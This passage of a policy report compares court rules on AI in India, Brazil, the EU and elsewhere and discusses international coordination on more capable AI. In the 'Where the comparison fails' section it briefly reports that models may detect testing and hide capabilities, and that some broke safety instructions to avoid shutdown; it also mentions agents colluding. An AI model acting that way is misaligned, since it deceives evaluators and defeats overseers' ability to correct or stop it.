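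India's draft rules would require courts to audit every tool at least once a year, but only in-house, and would bar them from giving source code or datasets to outside auditors. CEPEJ's Charter and UNESCO's draft guidelines, by contrast, both favoured outside audits.

The committees follow the structure of the Indian judiciary, in which High Courts have their own powers. A national Apex Body would set minimum standards, and each High Court would have an AI committee and a secretariat to approve tools and record incidents. A new research centre would track foreign legal developments, so future borrowing may be easier to document.

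Unlike most of the foreign texts, the draft requires courts to look actively for useful AI, and a court that refuses a tool must give written reasons. China's Opinions also push courts to adopt AI, but India's case backlog gave it enough reason to do so without China's example.

### Objections from lawyers and others

LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* calls the draft India's first attempt at a comprehensive, binding national framework. Whether it can bind anyone outside the Supreme Court is disputed. SCAORA, the association of advocates who file cases there, points out that the draft doesn't identify its legal basis. LiveLaw reports SCAORA's view that Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court regulate its own procedure but not that of the High Courts.

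JNU raises the same problem and adds that the draft lets the chief justice of each High Court choose when the rules take effect there. India has 25 High Courts, so a litigant's protection could depend on the state. JNU recommends binding rules for the Supreme Court and a model for the other courts to adopt. The rules would then spread within India much as they do between countries, with one court choosing to follow another.

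Two professional associations objected to the draft's AI disclosure requirement. SCAORA, a lawyers' association, wants it removed for lawyers, arguing that they are already personally responsible for their filings, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. Studycafe's *CAAS Suggests Changes to Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations* reports that CAAS, an accountants' association, would keep the requirement but limit it, warning that a literal reading would make nearly every filing in India "AI-assisted".

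CAAS would require disclosure only when AI wrote the substance of a filing. Grammar, formatting, search, transcription and translation would be exempt if the filer had verified the result. In its submission, published by TaxGuru, CAAS calls the rule that makes filers answerable for false AI content "the real lock on this door". The case for limiting disclosure is persuasive, since a judge learns nothing from a certificate attached to every filing. But many invented citations come from search, so that exemption works only if filers check the results.

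CAAS also wants independent technical auditors. An in-house audit protects confidential data, but the auditors would work for the institution that chose the tool. Mondaq's *Critical Analysis of India's Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar concern about the Apex Body, because a Supreme Court judge chairs it and the Chief Justice nominates most of its members.

Critics also brought foreign evidence into the debate. Alternative Law Forum, a legal advocacy group, opens its response with UNESCO's survey but wrongly says the 44% of respondents who used AI tools at work were judges.

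### Still a draft

The court extended the deadline for public comment from 20 June to 15 July. Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November 2026. Three days earlier, Chief Justice Surya Kant had argued that a ban would only drive AI use underground, according to Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026). The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules* (2026) reports that he also asked CLEA, a legal education body, to write model rules on disclosing AI use. This was only a proposal, but it may mean that the dispute over disclosure is unsettled.

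India is funding and introducing AI tools in its courts before the rules are final. The government has earmarked 535.7 million rupees for AI, blockchain and similar technology in the current phase of the eCourts programme, according to The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026).

The court has not drafted equivalent rules for India's government agencies. In August the Supreme Court refused a request to set guidelines for AI use by the national and state governments and asked the central government to consider the matter, as Shrivastava (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*. The refusal leaves in place the gap between people in court and welfare applicants that Sahdev criticised.

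### Agreement on principles

India's draft shares its main principles with nearly every earlier text. National AI strategies show the same pattern on a larger scale. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy. They analysed 74 strategies available in English, including updated versions, and recorded which goals, methods and principles each mentioned.

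| What the strategy mentions | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| Making laws or regulations | Fewer than 30 |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that strategies converge on economic aims and ethical language but much less on measures to put that language into practice. They warn of "ethics washing", or ethical language without follow-through. Their method supports the first conclusion better than the warning. In the study, a single sentence on ethics counts as much as a chapter, and strategies are statements of intent, so a country's enforceable duties may be in its laws instead. The study also leaves out at least 21 countries whose strategies were not publicly available or not in English.

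Similarity is also weak evidence of who influenced whom. African strategies were closest to their regional model, the African Union's, but the African Union may have summarised what its members already wanted. The study didn't test the direction of influence.

### Disagreement on duties

Court rules diverge in the specific duties they impose. India's draft, Brazil's 2025 resolution and the EU AI Act share the principle that a human should make the final decision, but they attach different duties to it.

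| Issue | India's draft | Brazil's Resolution 615 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | Banned in court | Banned in the reasoning of decisions | Partly banned, otherwise high-risk |
| Telling the parties | Required if AI materially assists | Left to the judge in each ruling | Required for high-risk systems that help decide about people |
| Checking the tool | Yearly in-house audits | Impact assessments for high-risk tools, and audits if the national committee orders them | Risk management and documents from the provider |
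| Status in late 2026 | Draft | In force | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |

Despite these differences, India and Brazil could both truthfully report that their texts call for transparency and human oversight.

Public registers of government AI can be compared more precisely, because each has set fields for agencies to fill in. Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the registers' fields into 23 kinds of information. Every register had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible, and 14 had one for a description. Only the American register had a field for how to appeal. Two registers had fields for risks, two for the legal basis and two for outside evaluation.

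The study measured the similarity of two registers by dividing the number of fields they shared by the number that appeared in either. If one register has ten fields, another has eight and they share six, the score is 6 out of 12, or 0.5. The average across 120 pairs was 0.53. If registers copied whatever was popular at the time, those created around the same time should be more alike. Pairs created within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and pairs further apart averaged 0.504. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18% of the time, so the study found no significant convergence.

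This doesn't rule out borrowing, because the sample is small and a country may copy a register that is five years old. The missing fields are more informative. Governments widely agree that the public should know which AI systems exist, but few registers ask for the information a person would need to challenge one. Fields that do exist may also be left empty. The American register had the most fields, 21, but on average agencies had filled in only about 55% of them. Argentina's had five, and all were complete.

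Few governments require agencies to disclose their uses of AI. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had compulsory lists of those uses. Another ten had voluntary lists.

### Little evidence on practice

CEPEJ's 2026 report shows how European courts use AI, although it is not a census. By June 2026 its list of tools had 176 entries, 51 of them added in 2025. National contacts and an online form supply the information, and a board of experts sorts it. Some countries list parts of one system separately, and the list includes an Australian tool and general chatbots such as Gemini.

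Of the new tools, 33 offered decision support, 25 gave information or assistance and two predicted outcomes, with many tools in more than one category. CEPEJ links the growth in decision support to language models that help with research and drafting. Decision support includes both software that summarises a file and software that calculates a criminal sentence, so some of the 33 tools bear more directly on the judge's decision than others. CEPEJ had no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision.

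Courts that accept the same principle use quite different software. A Bulgarian model on the list analyses past rulings, predicts outcomes and drafts judicial documents, while India's draft would forbid using AI to predict the outcomes of disputes. A Swiss tool removes names from a query before sending it to an outside chatbot and restores them in the answer. India's draft would require written permission before a court sent sensitive data to an outside system, but it describes no comparable technical method.

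CEPEJ found that countries had no systematic way to collect data on what these tools achieve. AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but there is no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. A court choosing between the Brazilian, Colombian and Indian approaches to disclosure can compare the texts of the rules but has no systematic data on their results.

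## 2026: what this means for coordinating rules on more capable AI

Courts are still writing rules for chatbots, while AI developers have moved on to agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists appointed by the United Nations General Assembly, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. Governments that want common rules for such systems can learn something from the courts, but less than the similarities suggest.

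### The delay between use and rule

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Counting from that day gives a rough measure of how long courts and international bodies took to write rules for generative AI.

| Text | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Growth in AI task length by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's Constitutional Court ruling | 2 August 2024 | 20 | 7 times |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | 11 March 2025 | 27 | 14 times |
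| UNESCO's final guidelines | 3 December 2025 | 36 | 35 times |
| India's draft rules | 3 June 2026 | 42 | 64 times |

The last column assumes that task length doubled every seven months, the slower of the two rates. At that rate, task length doubled six times in India's 42 months, a 64-fold increase. Doubling every four months would give a more than 1,400-fold increase, but that pace probably didn't hold for the whole period. The study measured software tasks, so the column shows how fast the technology advanced, but not how much riskier it became for people in court.

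Developers replaced their leading models several times in those years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, then GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. By June 2026 the company had reached GPT-5.6, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By the time Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on the Cartagena judgment, OpenAI had released two major successors to the model the judge had used.

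Some rules, such as a duty to check every citation or a requirement that the judge decide the case, apply to any model, however capable. Rules tied to a particular kind of tool become outdated faster, as Brazil's 2020 resolution did once judges could open a chatbot on a phone.

The delay also depends on what one counts as a rule. Courts in New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom issued guidance on generative AI during 2023, within 13 months of ChatGPT's release. The New York judge in *Mata v. Avianca* was able to punish lawyers for invented citations less than seven months after the release because an old rule already made them responsible for what they signed. General duties can cover new tools from the start, which is a good reason to write some rules for more capable AI in terms of conduct rather than technology.

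### What may carry over

Court rules on generative AI usually followed an incident, as in Colombia, Brazil and India. The United Nations panel describes a similar problem for advanced AI, an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. Courts could wait because the first incidents had small consequences. The family in Cartagena won its case, and the lawyers in New York paid $5,000.

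A second pattern is that a shared supplier can spread a fault to many countries at once, as happened with invented citations. The supply of AI models is no less concentrated now. The United Nations panel cites figures showing that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies developed 91% of them. A flaw in one widely used model could therefore appear in a Brazilian court and an Indian benefits office in the same week, though the supplier could also fix it for everyone.

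AI agents could also cause faults that no single office would notice. The panel warns that several agents working at once may miscoordinate, conflict or collude. If two agencies each let an agent handle claims, each agent might pass its own tests and still cause problems when the two interact.

Countries also tend to agree on principles long before anyone can enforce them. All 193 members of UNESCO backed its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and 46 countries support the OECD's 2019 AI principles, but Golpayegani and colleagues point out that both are political commitments without legal force. CEPEJ adopted its Charter in December 2018, and the EU's high-risk duties for courts, now postponed, will start nine years later, in December 2027. Governments negotiating over advanced AI should expect to agree on a declaration early and wait much longer for binding rules.

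### Where the comparison fails

Courts are public monopolies in which one authority can instruct every judge in the country, judges explain their decisions in writing, and a higher court can correct a mistake, as India's Supreme Court did when it annulled two rulings that rested on invented cases. None of this applies to the companies that build the most capable models. They decide privately what data to train on, which safeguards to add and when to release a model.

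AI products can also cause harm before any court or agency buys them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 expert discussion. One participant said that OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had caused a recent breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rules for users would not have prevented such a breach.

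A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* argues that nobody can practically contain such a model after publication.

The evidence is also harder to get. Anyone with a free legal database can find that a cited case does not exist, but government experts assessing whether a model is dangerous mostly see the test data that its developer chooses to share. The United Nations panel adds that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and may then hide what they can do. In laboratory settings, some models have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

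These differences are large, but two need qualifying. Some court and agency errors cannot be reversed. An appeal cannot return months spent in prison, and compensation could not restore the marriages that some parents lost in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The concentration of AI development could also make coordination easier than it was for courts, where every country had to write its own rules. Rules for the most capable models need to reach only a few companies, mostly in two countries, though everyone else then depends on what those two governments decide.

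The comparison is therefore most useful for public bodies that adopt more capable tools. A benefits agency that gives an AI agent authority over claims will face the questions about notice, records and appeals that SyRI and Robodebt raised. For dangers that arise during development, the courts' record is mainly a reason not to rely on waiting for an incident, then a ruling, then imitation abroad. That process took 20 months to produce even the first of these four texts, and it worked as well as it did because the damage could mostly be repaired.

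### What the existing channels can compel

Governments already have several channels for cooperating on AI, but few of them can force anyone to do anything.

| Channel | What it can require | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Ratifying countries must protect rights, provide remedies and report | Not in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing | Active, with a second Dialogue due in May 2027 |
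| EU incident reporting | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | High-risk duties for courts and agencies start in December 2027 |
| OECD incident database | Nothing | Active |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nothing without the developers' agreement | Active |
| US-China talks | Nothing in any published text | A dialogue and an incident channel announced |

The convention is the only treaty among them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories by June 2026 and shows that the EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratification in November. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories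 ratified it this December, the treaty could not enter into force before April 2027.

The treaty's text appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Public authorities and the companies acting for them must follow it. People must receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, which is more than Brazil's court rules offer a litigant. Each country must report on its progress within two years and set up an independent oversight body. But countries settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and the treaty gives no court the power to fine them.

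The convention is weaker on the companies that develop advanced AI. Each country may apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The EU chose to rely on its AI Act. The convention leaves out national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Much of what worries governments about advanced AI happens before systems are available for use, but the convention excludes research at that stage unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

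Brazil, China, Colombia and India have not signed the treaty. A country outside the Council of Europe that did not help write it can join only by invitation, once it is in force.

The UN bodies reach more countries but have no power over them. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses. In earlier consultations, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This may help governments with opposing interests accept the panel's findings, but it leaves those governments to choose the rules.

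Some jurisdictions are making incident reporting compulsory. The EU will require it from providers of high-risk systems, and California already has a public reporting law covering four categories of risk. California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, because reports based on different definitions are hard to compare. The OECD offers a common set of categories, and a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers that began with the G7 now encourages its use. The G7 leaders did not mention that framework in the texts they adopted in June.

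The national institutes that test advanced models have the most relevant expertise. Several of them, including the American and British ones, formed an international network in November 2024. The American institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The testers get access only on terms the company has accepted, and the network cannot order a company to delay a release.

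The United States and China, the two governments that could do most to coordinate rules on more capable AI, held talks in autumn 2026. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a September summit the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement included this. Without published wording, officials cannot check whether either country is complying.

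### Control at the source

The strongest intervention of 2026 came from the United States acting alone. On 2 June the White House issued an order creating a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order states it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to require American approval before foreign nationals could use two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

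Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users on that scale, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls against an AI model already in service. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and the risk no different from that of other models on sale, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and the models returned the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted customers at first.

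The episode shows that a government can quickly stop a dangerous model that runs on servers within its reach. No court rule or treaty in this field has worked that quickly. But the legal basis is disputed. Export law covers the transfer of technology, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers only sent requests to a model in the United States and received answers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Developers and foreign governments therefore cannot know which findings would lead to another withdrawal.

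The June order cut allied governments off from a model that many were using to find security weaknesses. A technology-industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Some firms are already turning to Chinese models. Courts face the same risk. Rio de Janeiro's court drafting tool, ASSIS, runs on OpenAI's models. The June order did not affect it, but a similar one could cut off access overnight, and neither the judges nor Brazil's government would have any say.

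### Four options and their costs

Public bodies could start with a shared register of incidents. A court that found a fault in a commercial model could then warn every other court using it, which would be most valuable where one supplier serves many countries. Brazil already requires its courts to report harmful incidents to the CNJ within 72 hours, and a shared register could draw on those reports. Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations shows that one person can build a useful international list at little cost. But he relies largely on published rulings, which seldom mention mistakes by benefits agencies.

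Registers of AI systems are hard to combine unless they identify systems in the same way. Das and Guha compared the Dutch government's list of 1,507 AI systems with 168 Dutch entries in a European collection and could confirm only nine matches. They propose that registers share a few common fields (an identifier, the responsible organisation, the system's stage and the date of the last update), with optional modules for matters such as risk and appeals. An incident register would also need the supplier and the model version so that a court could tell whether a fault reported abroad affects its own tool. The main drawbacks are the staff time required, the need to protect confidential cases and the embarrassment to agencies. Agencies may hide their mistakes if reporting them leads straight to punishment, but they may also ignore the duty to report if there are no consequences for doing so.

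Common test suites would help agencies that cannot examine a model themselves. Courts could begin by testing citations, since software can check a model's answers against an official database. Countries could share the test format and scoring, but each would need its own questions, because models know some countries' law much better than others'. They would have to keep those questions private and replace them regularly, because a model may have seen published answers in training.

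Tests of agents cost more because they require a simulated office or computer network instead of a list of questions. Tests for dangerous abilities also need deeper access to the model than ordinary customers get. In July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. American and European institutes probably would not share sensitive tests with it, but sharing tests of translation or legal citation would carry much less risk.

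Purchasing terms are the quickest option because they need no new law. A court can refuse to sign unless the supplier promises to report incidents, keep logs, allow outside tests, give notice before changing the model and help the court switch to another product. Brazil's court rules already require a right to end a contract if the supplier disobeys the country's judges. A small court has little bargaining power against a large AI company, so several countries would do better to agree on standard terms and buy together, though they might pay more or have fewer suppliers to choose from. Contracts don't cover staff use of free chatbots, and they can also weaken safety. Tanner and colleagues report that a US presidential memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

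A treaty setting minimum rules would give people the firmest rights, but it would take time. The Council of Europe's convention has been open for signature for 27 months and has one ratification. Brazil took the same time after ChatGPT's release to write a new set of court rules. A worldwide treaty would be harder because countries are forming rival groups. Twenty-nine have signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Some countries may want to belong to both, but neither group has produced common safety rules.

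For the most serious risks, an agreement between the United States and China may matter more than a treaty among many countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has about 15%. The participants in the July discussion thought the UN would achieve little unless those two governments cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. A written list of the events that each side must report to the other would be a modest start. The two governments could adopt it without agreeing on how to regulate AI, and it would specify what to report through the incident channel announced in September.
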